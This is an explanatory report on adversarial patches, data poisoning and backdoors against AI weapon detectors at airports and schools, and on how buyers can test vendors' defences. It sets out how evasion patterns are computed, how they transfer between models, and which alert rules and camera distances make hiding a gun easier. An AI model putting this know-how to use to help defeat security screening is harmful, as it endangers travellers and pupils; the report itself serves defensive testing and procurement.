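# Adversarial attacks and data poisoning against image-based threat detection, and how buyers test vendors' defences

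## How image-based threat detectors work and where they can be attacked

Image-based threat detection uses software to find weapons and other prohibited items in X-ray images of baggage or in security camera footage. At airports, the software checks cabin bags and is called an automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS) in Europe. Schools and other public buildings run related products on their existing cameras to find guns carried in view. Most of these products use deep learning. Engineers train a neural network on many labelled images until its output agrees with the labels, rather than writing rules for what a pistol looks like.

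Any trained network makes some mistakes. An attacker who studies the network can also cause mistakes by changing the scene in front of the scanner or camera, and one who can tamper with the training images can train mistakes into it in advance. Buyers can rarely inspect the network or its training data, but they can learn the steps by which the system gets from an image to an alarm, and every attack enters at one of those steps.

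### From image to alarm

An X-ray scanner sends a beam through the bag, and denser contents weaken the beam more. Most security machines measure this loss at two or more beam energies, which gives more information about the material, and then colour the image using a table that assigns a colour to each type of material (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025, *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*). Most installed machines produce flat images from one direction. Computed tomography (CT) scanners cost more and combine many slices into a three-dimensional volume.

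The detector takes this image, usually resized and normalised, and outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "knife" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores are good for ranking boxes, but they can be read as probabilities only if the vendor has calibrated and checked them. Otherwise, a score of 0.8 does not mean that the box holds a knife eight times out of ten.

The vendor or the operator then sets an alarm threshold, *t*, and the system raises an alarm if the highest score in the bag reaches it. With a lower *t*, the system catches more weapons but also stops more harmless bags. An attacker who wants a weapon to pass must push the score of every box in the bag below *t*, while one who wants a false alarm needs to raise only one box's score to *t*.

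A human screener reviews the alarm. The *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a survey of ten APIDS vendors by the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA), describes how this usually works. A coloured box appears around the item on the screener's monitor within a few seconds. Most products can display the threat category and the confidence score, but few show the score by default. The screener either resolves the alarm on screen or sends the bag to a recheck station.

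A camera-based gun detector applies the same steps to video frames. Each frame is an ordinary photograph, in which a near object hides a far one. Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues point out in *Seeing Through the Data* that objects in an X-ray image look translucent and blend into each other from front to back. An attack designed for one kind of image therefore will not simply carry over to the other. The human step differs too. In a typical school installation, a reviewer at the vendor's monitoring centre or in the school looks at the flagged frame before anyone calls the police.

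### Detection rate, false alarm rate and mAP

Two rates measure how such a system performs in use. The detection rate is the share of real threats that trigger an alarm; a threat that does not is a miss. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags or scenes that trigger one. Both rates depend on the threshold *t*, so they have to be measured at the same setting. If a vendor quotes the detection rate from a low threshold and the false alarm rate from a high one, the system cannot achieve both at once.

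Research papers mostly report mean average precision (mAP) instead. To calculate it, researchers collect all the boxes of one class that the detector drew on a test set, rank them by confidence and work down the list. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled object's box enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and mAP50 requires at least 0.5. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision (AP) for that class, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes.

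An invented example shows how far AP can be from a detection rate. Suppose a test set contains ten guns, and the detector finds all ten but gives ten harmless objects higher scores than any of the guns. If *t* is below the guns' scores, the detection rate is 100%. If *t* is between the guns' scores and the harmless objects' scores, the detection rate is zero. The AP is the same in both cases because it is calculated from the whole ranked list. Precision is 1/11 at the first gun, 2/12 at the second and 10/20 at the last, and the ten values average 0.33. Another common convention replaces each precision with the best value further down the list, which gives the same detector an AP of 0.50. Cani and colleagues warn that mAP has several implementations and that papers often fail to describe the one they used.

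Averaging over classes also hides large differences between them. Isaac-Medina and colleagues trained six detectors on three public X-ray data sets. One detector, Cascade R-CNN, had an mAP of 0.827 across twelve classes on the "easy" test images from PIDray, one of those data sets, but its AP was 0.984 for wrenches and 0.158 for guns. The detector with the highest mAP on those images, 0.906, had an AP of only 0.506 for guns. Confusion between classes and badly ranked false boxes also lower AP, so the 0.158 doesn't mean that Cascade R-CNN missed 84% of the guns. But a buyer who took the mAP of 0.827 to mean "finds 83% of weapons" would be badly misinformed about guns, the class that matters most. The score also doesn't measure how often the detector would stop a harmless bag, because every image in that test contains exactly one prohibited item.

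mAP is useful to engineers who compare two models on the same images. For a purchase, the buyer needs the detection rate for each class of threat and the false alarm rate on harmless traffic, both at the threshold that will be in force on site.

### Rare threats and frequent alarms

Weapons in bags are so rare that most alarms can be false even when a detector catches most weapons. Suppose a hypothetical airport screens 10,000 bags a day, one bag in 100,000 contains a weapon, and the detector has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Staff would deal with about 500 false alarms a day, but a weapon would arrive only once every ten days on average. That is about 5,000 false alarms for each weapon, and with some weapons missed, roughly one alarm in 5,600 would be real.

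At two minutes per alarm, 500 alarms take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day. If an attacker or a bad software update raised the false alarm rate to 15%, staff would need 50 hours a day. The operator would then be under pressure to raise *t*, which would shorten the queue but increase the number of missed threats.

Misses are much harder to notice because a missed weapon sets off no alarm and so leaves no trace in the alarm log. About 36 weapons arrive at this airport in a year, and the software misses three or four of them. If an attacker cut the detection rate from 90% to 50%, the expected number of alarms would fall by 0.04 a day, out of 500, and nobody watching the alarm count would see the difference. The operator can learn the detection rate only by sending test items through the lane, and can learn how the system holds up under attack only if some of those items are designed to fool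 the software.

Camera systems have the same problem, but their false alarm rate is measured per frame. A school with 100 cameras that analyses one frame per second from each, for ten hours a day, processes 3.6 million frames. If one harmless frame in a million set off an alarm, the school would have three or four false alarms a day, though in practice they would come in clusters because neighbouring frames resemble each other. A per-frame rate can therefore look tiny and still be unworkable, so buyers should ask for the number of false alarms per site per day.

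### How vendors train, connect and update their products

Vendors treat most of their engineering as a trade secret, so CASRA's survey is still useful, though its answers date from 2021 to 2023. CASRA contacted 16 companies and described the products of ten, including the scanner manufacturers Smiths Detection, Rapiscan, Leidos and Nuctech and the software firms SeeTrue and Neural Guard. It had only first-round answers from Rapiscan and Smiths Detection.

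Most of the vendors said they need hundreds or thousands of images to teach the system a new type of item. Packing real weapons into real bags and scanning them is slow and expensive, so some vendors merge scans of threats into separately recorded scans of harmless baggage. Auxilia and Dimensionless Technologies told CASRA that they used both real and merged images, while Pangiam, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection reported using only real recordings. CASRA was concerned that merging can leave artefacts, which the network may learn to detect instead of the weapon. A detector with that fault would do well on merged test images and badly on real bags, so a buyer should know which kind of image the vendor used for training and which for testing.

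Products also connect to the scanner in different ways. Some run on the scanner's own computer. Others run on a separate machine between an X-ray scanner and its monitor, and read the video signal from the cable. Neural Guard, for instance, captures the scanner's output as a colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels. A few products can also run on a central server that handles several lanes, and Neural Guard offered a cloud version. Each arrangement has its own weak points. A separate machine adds a cable and a computer to secure, and an intruder who breaks into a central server can reach several lanes at once.

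None of the vendors planned to let a system learn while in operation. According to CASRA, such a system might learn never to raise an alarm, because almost every bag is harmless, and regulators would have to certify something that kept changing. Most vendors do, however, collect images and feedback from the field, retrain in the background and send out an update after any recertification. Pangiam described a shared model that would improve with data from different airports. SeeTrue upgraded its installations remotely or on site. The collection of field data is the obvious target for an attacker who wants to corrupt the training data, and the harm would arrive later in a routine update.

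The survey contains little performance data. CASRA summarised the detection rates it received as above 80% and often above 90%, and the false alarm rates as almost 0% to 10%. Only two of the ten companies gave detection figures in the public version. Nuctech claimed 85% to 98%, and Rapiscan claimed at least 90% for guns and at least 80% for knives. Each vendor chose its own test items, and CASRA cautions that the numbers are not comparable. CASRA's published questions did not cover resistance to attack.

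Frankfurt Airport has since put AI detection into regular operation on more than 50 CT scanners, according to Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*. Security staff there still make the final decision about each item. Canada's screening authority, CATSA, was still planning its first trial when it published *Beyond the Checkpoint*. By July 2026, the European Civil Aviation Conference's public list of certified products (ECAC, 2026) included two APIDS developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection.

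Four of the companies in the survey told CASRA that an on-site acceptance test was unnecessary, or at least not typically required. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) now requires a site acceptance test for each piece of security equipment that an airport installs, followed by routine tests. This requirement refers to "equipment", while other parts of the same rules list equipment and software separately, so it may not cover APIDS added to a scanner the airport already owns. An airport making that addition would do well to write the test into the contract.

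### Alarm-only viewing

In the older arrangement, a screener looks at every image and the software draws boxes on some of them. Under alarm-only viewing, the screener sees a bag's image only if the software raises an alarm, and all other bags go through without anyone looking inside.

Since April 2023, European law has allowed APIDS software to clear some bags without a screener viewing the image. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), a screener must view each image from ordinary X-ray equipment. Where the lane uses an explosive detection system (EDS), a scanner that raises alarms for explosive material, either a screener views each image or APIDS software analyses it, and a screener must resolve every APIDS alarm. *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, April 2026) reported that Smiths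 Detection's APIDS had approval for alarm-only screening on its CT scanner for cabin baggage. EDS already clears some hold baggage without a human viewing the image, according to the *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

Alarm-only viewing, in which screeners see only the images that the software flags, spares them the monotonous work of looking at thousands of harmless images. People tire and lose concentration at this work, whereas software does not. However, screeners can then no longer catch the weapons that the software misses. Let *m* be the share of weapons that the software misses, *h* the share of those misses that a screener would find by viewing the image anyway, and *c* the share of true alarms that the screener wrongly dismisses. With a screener viewing every image, the share of weapons that the lane misses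 is *m*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *m*)*c*. With alarm-only viewing, it is *m* + (1 − *m*)*c*. The table uses invented values, with *c* at 5% throughout.

| Arrangement | Weapons missed when the software misses 10% | Weapons missed when an attack raises this to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Screener views every image and finds 70% of the software's misses | 7.5% | 20% |
| Screener views every image and finds 30% of the software's misses | 11.5% | 44% |
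| Alarm-only viewing | 14.5% | 62% |

The gap between the first and last rows is seven percentage points in ordinary operation, which an airport might accept for shorter queues, but it grows to 42 points under attack. An airport that uses only the ordinary figures to decide on alarm-only viewing leaves out most of the risk.

The middle row allows for the possibility that human viewing is less effective than it seems. ICAO warns that screeners may become complacent and rely too much on the box, since people tend to accept what an algorithm recommends. A screener who trusts the boxes may only glance at an unmarked image and miss threats in it. CASRA's *June 2025 experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) used eye-tracking to study how long screeners fixate on threats with and without APIDS, but the announcement came before the results. Until such figures exist for a given product,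 an airport that has a screener view every image should measure *h* in its own lane.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack changes the scene or image at the time of use so that a trained detector errs. Researchers usually treat it as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the change that most reduces the detector's highest score for the object, within some limit such as a maximum printed area, and succeeds once that score drops below *t*. To cause a false alarm, the attacker maximises the score instead.

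Poisoning means tampering with training images or labels so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data or altering the model file. A backdoored model can perform as well as a clean one on images without the trigger, so a good score in an ordinary acceptance test does not rule out a backdoor.

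How much an attacker can do depends heavily on what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, its learned weights and how the system processes images before the model receives them. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals but may still be able to put objects in front of the system and observe whether it raises an alarm. An attacker who can see confidence scores learns far more than one who sees only whether there was an alarm, which is a reason to restrict access to the scores.

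Vendors' secrecy puts most outsiders in the black-box position, but an attacker can still build an attack on a different model and try it on the vendor's, which researchers call transfer. The materials are easy to get, since Cani and colleagues list fifteen public data sets of X-ray images and have published code and trained weights from their comparison of ten detectors. How well attacks transfer to commercial products has to be tested, even if a vendor gives assurances that "nobody knows our model".

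A contract should distinguish these attacks from two other kinds of failure, because different people have to fix them. One is ordinary error, which needs no attacker. Suppose a detector finds 950 of 1,000 test weapons. If the 50 missed weapons have something in common, a traveller who carries a weapon without knowing about this weak spot will benefit from it about 5% of the time, but one who knows about it can exploit it every time. Misses do tend to have something in common. Isaac-Medina and colleagues found that the objects their six detectors missed differed statistically from those in the data sets as a whole. Exploiting such a weak spot requires no mathematics if a person knows what the detector misses, so lists of what a product fails to detect should be protected as carefully as the model.

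Conventional hacking targets the systems around the model. Someone with a stolen password can raise the threshold, feed an old recording into the video line or shut down the server, while the model itself works as designed. Passwords, patches and separated networks protect against this, and the site's IT department knows how to check them. They don't help against evasion, in which the attacker never logs in to anything and the only trace is a slightly odd-looking image that staff may never look at. An attacker can also combine hacking with an attack on the model, for example by breaking in and replacing the model file with a backdoored one.

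### Writing a threat statement

Before asking vendors about their defences, a buyer should write down which attacks matter at the site. One page is enough. It should state the attacker's goal (a miss, a flood of false alarms or loss of service), what the attacker knows and can reach, and how much time and money the attacker has. Otherwise, a vendor can say it tested for adversarial attacks without having tested the ones that matter at the site.

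The table shows the page filled in for two invented sites. The entries are judgements that a real buyer would adjust with help from the police or the aviation authority.

| | Airport lane with alarm-only viewing | School with camera-based gun detection |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | APIDS on a CT scanner, 10,000 bags a day; screeners see only bags with alarms | Software on 100 existing cameras; a reviewer checks each alarm before anyone calls the police |
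| First priority | A miss: a weapon passes and nobody has viewed the image | False alarms: armed police confront pupils, or staff stop believing alerts |
| Second priority | A flood of false alarms, which overloads the recheck station and creates pressure to raise the threshold | A miss of a gun carried in open view |
| Third priority | Loss of service: the lane closes or falls back on manual viewing | Loss of service: cameras or the alert channel stop working and nobody notices |
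| Knowledge | Product name and general method; perhaps a similar model trained on public data; not the vendor's weights | Where the cameras are and how staff react to alarms; little about the model |
| Access | Can send bags through the lane, at the risk of a search each time; an insider at the vendor could reach training data or updates | On site every day, often as a pupil; can stand in front of the cameras and watch what follows |
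| Budget | Months of work, specialist help and tens of thousands of euros | A few hours and very little money |
| Who might still notice | Staff at other checks in the lane, not all of which cover the same items | Anyone near the gun |

The airport's first concern is missed threats because, by the arithmetic above, no second reviewer makes up for a detection rate that an attack has lowered. The attacker may also be well organised and willing to spend months preparing. This buyer should question vendors most closely about evasion by someone who has a comparable model, and about who can alter training data and updates. As a precaution, the buyer can also use the statement to request white-box test results, since it cannot check how well the vendor keeps its secrets.

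The school's order seems reasonable, even though it bought the system to find guns, because a camera records only what is in view. Someone who keeps a gun in a bag until the last moment defeats the system without attacking the model, and so gains little from an elaborate printed pattern. A false alarm is easy to provoke, and the consequences can be serious even when nobody intended it. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) describes one district whose system identified six real firearms and another whose system mistook a bag of chips for a weapon and brought in the police. For this buyer, the quality and speed of the human review deserve as many questions as the detector. Detection performance at the school's own distances and in its own light probably matters more than resistance to optimised patterns.

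The school's reviewer can stop a false alarm but, unlike an airport screener who views every image, cannot catch a threat the detector missed. Nobody watches the 100 camera feeds, so a frame that doesn't raise an alarm goes unseen. In effect, the school also has alarm-only viewing, though it didn't choose it.

Loss of service comes last in both columns, but it is still serious at an airport. In February 2026, Cologne/Bonn Airport briefly suspended departures after police cleared the security area as a precaution, one day after new screening technology came into use (Connor, *Germany*, 2026). Connor mentions no attack on detection software, but the incident shows how quickly doubt about one checkpoint can stop flights. An airport with a single security area might reasonably move this row to the top.

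The page should include a date and the product version, and the buyer should rewrite it whenever people's role in the process changes. If the airport in the table went back to having screeners view every image, detection would depend less on the software and more on the screeners. If the school let an alarm lock doors or call the police without human review, a single false alarm would do more harm than anything else on its list.

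## Attacks on camera-based detection with printed patterns

Since the late 2010s, researchers have computed printable patterns, called adversarial patches, that make a camera-based detector miss a person, car or road sign, or report one that isn't there. Published results range from almost total failure to no measurable effect. Much of this variation comes from differences in the tests, since a pattern pasted into a digital photograph is far more likely to fool a detector than a print placed in front of a commercial product.

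### The evasion objective

Every detector has a loss function, *L*, a number that is low when the output agrees with the correct labels and high when it does not. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the detector's weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a change *δ* to the image *x* that makes the loss as high as possible:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every colour value *i*

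Here *f* is the detector, *y* is the correct answer (a box around a gun, for example) and *ε* is the largest change allowed to any single colour value. If *ε* is small enough, a person cannot tell the two images apart.

The gradient shows which way to change each colour value. It is a list of slopes, one per value, each measuring how much the loss rises when that value increases slightly. Software computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, as in training. The attacker moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts any change larger than *ε* back to *ε*, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

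Tiny changes to an image can fool a detector because the effects of so many add up. An image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. If changing one value by one step moved the detector's score by a ten-millionth, then changing every value by four steps, each in whichever direction lowers the score, would reduce it by about 0.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

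To cause a false alarm, the attacker replaces *y* with the wrong answer they want and minimises the loss instead. Both calculations require the model's weights. An attacker without them relies on an attack made using another model, called a surrogate, also working on the target.

### From pixels to print

An attacker outside the system cannot edit the camera's pixels and can only put something in the scene, which changes part of the image. A physical attack therefore drops the small limit *ε* and confines the change to that part, where the pattern may take any colour a printer can produce. People can see the pattern, but they may not recognise it as an attack.

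The same print also looks different in every frame, as the person turns, walks away or steps into shadow. A pattern computed for one photograph would probably fail in the next, so the attacker looks for a pattern *p* that works on average:

minimise the average, over scenes *x* and conditions *τ*, of the highest score in *f*(*A*(*x*, *p*, *τ*))

*A* is software that places the pattern in the scene and simulates the condition *τ*, a combination of viewpoint, distance and lighting. At each step, the software draws a random batch of scenes and conditions, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern. This method, called expectation over transformation, makes the pattern robust to the simulated conditions, but the pattern may fail at a real site where conditions differ.

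Ink barely shows in an X-ray image, so attacks on baggage scanners, such as X-Adv, need other means.

### The first patches against detectors

Early patches fooled classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, but failed against Faster R-CNN, a detector that examines about 20,000 regions of each image. *DPatch* (2018) introduced patches computed to fool the detector itself. A 40-by-40-pixel patch inserted into a digital image could make the detector report only the patch and miss every real object.

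In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) attacked the detection of people, who vary much more in appearance than the stop signs in earlier physical attacks. Their target was YOLOv2, a fast detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass. They designed patches to lower the score for "there is an object here", the score for "this is a person", or the product of the two. Lowering the object score worked best. At a fixed threshold, it cut recall on a set of pedestrian photographs from 100% to 26%, whereas a patch of random noise cut it only to 87%. Lowering only the person score left recall at 78%, and the detector tended to report an object of some other class. Recall on the original photographs was 100% by definition, because they used YOLOv2's own boxes on those photographs as the correct answers.

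All these figures come from patches pasted digitally into photographs. Thys and colleagues also printed their patch and filmed people holding it. They wrote that it worked "quite well" but gave no success rate, and they noted that it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Researchers still disagree widely about how well patches transfer between detectors. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, records a much stronger claim from the early work, that patches trained on YOLO cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 1.72%.

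### Old patches and newer detectors

Transfer largely determines what an outsider can do to a commercial product. In July 2026, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, took patches computed for YOLOv2, which dates from 2017, and tried them on three YOLO versions from 2023 to 2025. For the older attacks, they used the patches that the original researchers had released. Three classic patches, including the one by Thys and colleagues, had little effect. Precision stayed above 96% and recall between 92% and 98%. (The text of the paper puts recall above 95% throughout, but two of the nine figures are lower.)

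Their own attack did much better on two of the three detectors. It adds a penalty whenever the detector finds the person again after a run of misses, which favours patterns that work for many frames in a row. On YOLO-v8n, recall fell to 64% and precision was 92%, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 75%. F1 was 79% on YOLO-v10n but 95% on YOLO-v12n, the newest of the three, which is hardly lower than with the older patches. YOLO-v12n may not be more robust in general, since a pattern computed for that model could still defeat it. In simulation, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time against the models it was computed for.

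Two studies from April 2026 reported stronger transfer. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, computed a patch for each of eight detectors and tested it on all eight. In every combination, mAP fell below 45%. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed each patch on two detectors so that it would exploit weaknesses they share. They compared it with a plain grey patch, a fair baseline because covering part of an object already makes it harder to detect. They computed their main patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so only the result on the third detector, SSD, measures transfer to an unseen model. On SSD, mAP was 57% with the grey patch and 32% with the attack. In another pairing, with Faster R-CNN as the unseen model,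 the figures were 47% and 34%.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. They counted an image as a success only if at least one person in it had no detection box touching them.

| Study | Pattern computed on | Tested on | Measure | Baseline | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2019 patch | YOLOv2 | YOLO-v8n | Recall | None given | 92% |
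| Huang and colleagues, own attack | YOLOv2 | YOLO-v8n | Recall | None given | 64% |
| Huang and colleagues, own attack | YOLOv2 | YOLO-v12n | Recall | None given | 92% |
| Yan and colleagues | YOLOv2 | YOLOv8 | mAP, pedestrian photographs | 100% by definition | 12% or less |
| Zhu and colleagues | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | SSD | mAP, all classes | 57% (grey patch) | 32% |
| Cao and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | Images with a person missed completely | 23% (random patch) | 47% |

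The entry for Yan and colleagues is an upper limit because their text and table are inconsistent about which axis shows the detector under attack. One reading gives 12% and the other less than 1%.

The results differ partly because some researchers reused an old patch and others computed a new one. Huang and colleagues tested the 2019 method with its original patch, made for YOLOv2, and YOLO-v8n kept an F1 score of 94%. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, the same method left YOLOv8 with an mAP of 16%. They apparently computed a new patch for each detector, since they report their own attack in that comparison only against the detector it was trained on. An attacker who knows which public model a product resembles can also compute a new patch for that model. A vendor's test with a patch downloaded from a 2019 project is therefore very little evidence that its product can resist such an attack.

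The choice of measure matters almost as much. A patch may break one good box around a person into several poor ones, or shrink it to the upper body. Cao and colleagues point out that both lower mAP even though the detector has still found the person. They computed a patch with an earlier attack, T-SEA, on YOLOv2 and tested it on Faster R-CNN. The attack looks powerful when measured by mAP, which was 53% with the T-SEA patch and 83% with a random patch. But the T-SEA patch completely hid a person in only 26% of images, compared with 23% for the random patch. A badly fitting box still raises an alarm if its confidence score is high enough, so the rate of complete hiding is closer to what a buyer needs to know.

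A patch's effect also depends on the test images. Many researchers compute their patches on photographs about 600 pixels wide, in which people appear large. Cao and colleagues tested the 2019 patch on eight other sets of higher-resolution images, most of them from driving, in which people appear smaller. Even YOLOv2, the detector the patch was made for, averaged 76% mAP with it, compared with 82% with a random patch.

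Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Huang and colleagues report a 79% success rate for their YOLOv2 pattern against Faster R-CNN in one comparison, but 4% to 30% for YOLO patterns against the same detector in another. A buyer shouldn't rely on a single transfer rate from any of these papers.

### Printed patterns in front of a camera

RAND, a US research organisation, describes digital delivery with white-box access as the best case for the attacker. A printed pattern, by contrast, has to work despite the effects of the printer, the lighting, the lens and the movement of whoever carries it. In Saukh's physical tests of YOLO patches, the effect depended notably on the patch's size, position, rotation, brightness and hue.

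Huang and colleagues ran the largest of the recent filmed tests. They dressed volunteers in clothing printed with an adversarial pattern and filmed them indoors and outdoors with a Hikvision surveillance camera mounted three or five metres up. In 392 of 525 images (75%), the confidence score was below the threshold of 0.5, and the mean score fell from 84% to 39%. The researchers had computed the pattern for YOLO-v5n, the same detector that scored the images, so this was a white-box test. Because they ran the camera's images through a research model, the test did not measure Hikvision's own analytics.

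The detection rate in these videos ranged from 8% to 36%, depending on how the person moved, compared with 100% in ordinary clothing. From a few directions, the patterns for two other detectors hardly worked, which is an argument for cameras with overlapping views. The team's simulations show why a test needs a baseline for each condition. Without any pattern, the detector missed 6% of people in sunshine and 31% on a clear night. A tester who filmed the attack at night and the baseline by day would attribute to the pattern many misses that the darkness caused.

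The two April studies offer weaker physical evidence. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials at each combination of three angles and three distances, but the distances were between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They describe this range as typical of surveillance, but a camera on a corridor ceiling is usually further away. Zhu and colleagues show photographs of successful attacks but report no success rate.

How long a person stays hidden matters more than the share of frames in which the detector fails. Cao and colleagues filmed from a car that drove slowly towards a person wearing a patch, and measured the longest unbroken period in which the detector, YOLOv4-tiny, did not report the person. This was 0.17 to 0.40 seconds for three older patches and 2.30 seconds for the team's own. If a school's software analyses one frame per second, a gap of 0.40 seconds will usually fall between two frames or affect one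 of them, while a gap of 2.30 seconds will affect two or three. The car test was simple, and the researchers say they could not fully control light and background.

Software that follows people from frame to frame can bridge short gaps in detection, but only if it doesn't depend too heavily on the detector. Huang and colleagues tested four tracking programs. With DeepSort, which links the detector's boxes over time, the longest period for which the program lost a person grew from 10 frames to 74. With SiamRPN++, which follows a patch of the image without calling the detector again, it grew only from 6 frames to 8. The review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) concludes that researchers should assess the whole surveillance pipeline rather than the model alone. This is sensible advice for buyers too, since they pay for the whole pipeline.

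Filmed tests are hard to repeat exactly. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a test that displays the patches on a flat screen, which keeps conditions the same for every detector and patch. A screen emits its own light and does not crease like cloth, so this method is better for comparing two products than for estimating the risk from a real garment.

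### Tests on commercial products

A finished product may use an unknown model and unknown image processing, and it may combine many frames before it reacts. The vendor may also have trained the model on attacked images, as in PBCAT, a form of adversarial training. There are few public tests of printed patterns on commercial products, and most involve cars, drones or phones.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, the sign reader in a car. Later attacks also succeeded, but each on a single car model. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that hide road signs from detectors. They generated the patterns for each attack using two public detectors as surrogates, then drove four popular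 car models past the printed results. Not every car reads both stop signs and speed limits, so they tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The attack failed every time in 28 of them. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models.

The other two combinations, both against the stop-sign reader of the same car, succeeded in all three runs. One of the two attacks had a published transfer rate of only 18.9%. An average is therefore a poor guide to a particular product, which may be immune to nearly everything or highly vulnerable to one pattern. Three runs per combination are also too few to rule out an attack, because one that works half the time would still fail three times in a row in one series out of eight.

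Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars remembered a detected sign until they had driven past its position, even when the researchers hid the sign for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a pattern that creates a false sign has to work only once. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results on this basis, the success rates of some white-box attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less.

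Whether a printed pattern defeats a gun detector depends partly on how many detections the software requires before it sends an alert. Suppose a pattern hides a gun in 90% of frames and the software analyses 20 frames while the gun is in view. If the frames were independent and a single detection triggered an alert, the pattern would prevent the alert only 12% of the time. If the vendor instead required three detections in a row, to reduce false alarms, the same pattern would succeed more than 98% of the time. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real figures would differ, but the alert rule can matter more than the detector. Buyers should ask how many frames an alert requires and test the product with that rule in force.

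Other commercial products were easier to fool than the cars. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports an attack on camera drones that follow a person, in which a printed pattern makes the drone come closer than it should. The attack worked on all three consumer drones tested, although the best pattern transferred between research models only 18.2% of the time. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, attacked face detection, the step that finds a face before any software tries to identify it. They computed patches on several public models at once and tested them with 17 volunteers on four brands of phone, a laptop and a surveillance camera with built-in temperature measurement. They report disabling face detection on these devices without knowing anything about the software inside.

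That surveillance camera is the closest thing in these studies to an installed security product. Face detection is probably easier to attack than gun detection, since the person stands near the camera and the patch covers part of the face. Even so, the results weaken a vendor's claim that attackers need access to its model. The car tests give reason to doubt that a pattern with a high success rate in a paper will defeat most products.

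### Patterns that cause false alarms

Researchers have spent more effort on hiding things from detectors than on making detectors report things that aren't there, but the same mathematics can do both. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) describes one of the best-known cases, in which researchers altered the surface of a model turtle until a classifier labelled it a rifle. This does not prove that a gun detector would raise an alarm, because a classifier must label whatever fills the image, whereas a detector can report nothing. In a driving simulator, however, Zhu and colleagues found that their patches caused false detections as well as misses.

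This attacker has an advantage if the product alerts on a single frame. If the software classified a pattern as a gun in only one frame out of ten, the pattern would have an 88% chance of setting off at least one alert in 20 independent frames. The three-in-a-row rule would cut this to under 2%. A school that fears false alarms more than misses may want the stricter rule, even though it helps someone trying to hide a gun.

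An optimised pattern looks like a gun only to the software, so a human reviewer should dismiss the alert in seconds. A stream of such alerts could still wear reviewers down. An object that also looks like a gun to people is more dangerous because it can fool the reviewer too, and making one requires no computation.

### What can be inferred about gun detectors

No one seems to have published a test of a printed adversarial pattern against a camera-based gun detector, either research or commercial. The evidence comes from tests on systems that recognise people, cars, faces and road signs, and buyers have to judge how much of it applies to gun detectors.

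Gun detectors almost certainly have the same basic vulnerability. According to *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025), researchers commonly detect guns with YOLO, Faster R-CNN and SSD, the same families that the patch studies attacked. The evasion objective doesn't depend on the class of object. Someone with a gun detector's weights could calculate gradients for the class "gun", as Thys and colleagues did for objects in general, and would very likely find patterns that work in digital images.

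It is much less clear whether such patterns would work on site, mainly because guns are small. The camera in Huang and colleagues' tests has 1,920 pixels across a field of view of about 88 degrees. At ten metres, that is roughly 100 pixels per metre, so a 20-centimetre handgun would be about 20 pixels long, or about 7 if the software shrinks the frame to a width of 640 pixels. A pattern confined to the gun would have almost no room for detail. *DPatch* showed in digital images that a patch elsewhere in the scene can also affect a detector, but nobody seems to have measured this for guns at realistic distances.

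The same lack of pixels makes detectors more likely to miss guns even without an attack. *CCTV-Gun* (2023), a benchmark for handgun detection, notes that footage of real crimes is often only 320 by 240 pixels, and calls the task much harder than general object detection. It also tests detectors on footage from a different collection than the one they were trained on. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* warns that existing methods may not be robust in difficult real scenes. If a detector already misses many guns at the far end of a corridor, an attacker gains little from using a pattern there. The pattern would matter most close to the camera and in good light, where the detector would otherwise be reliable.

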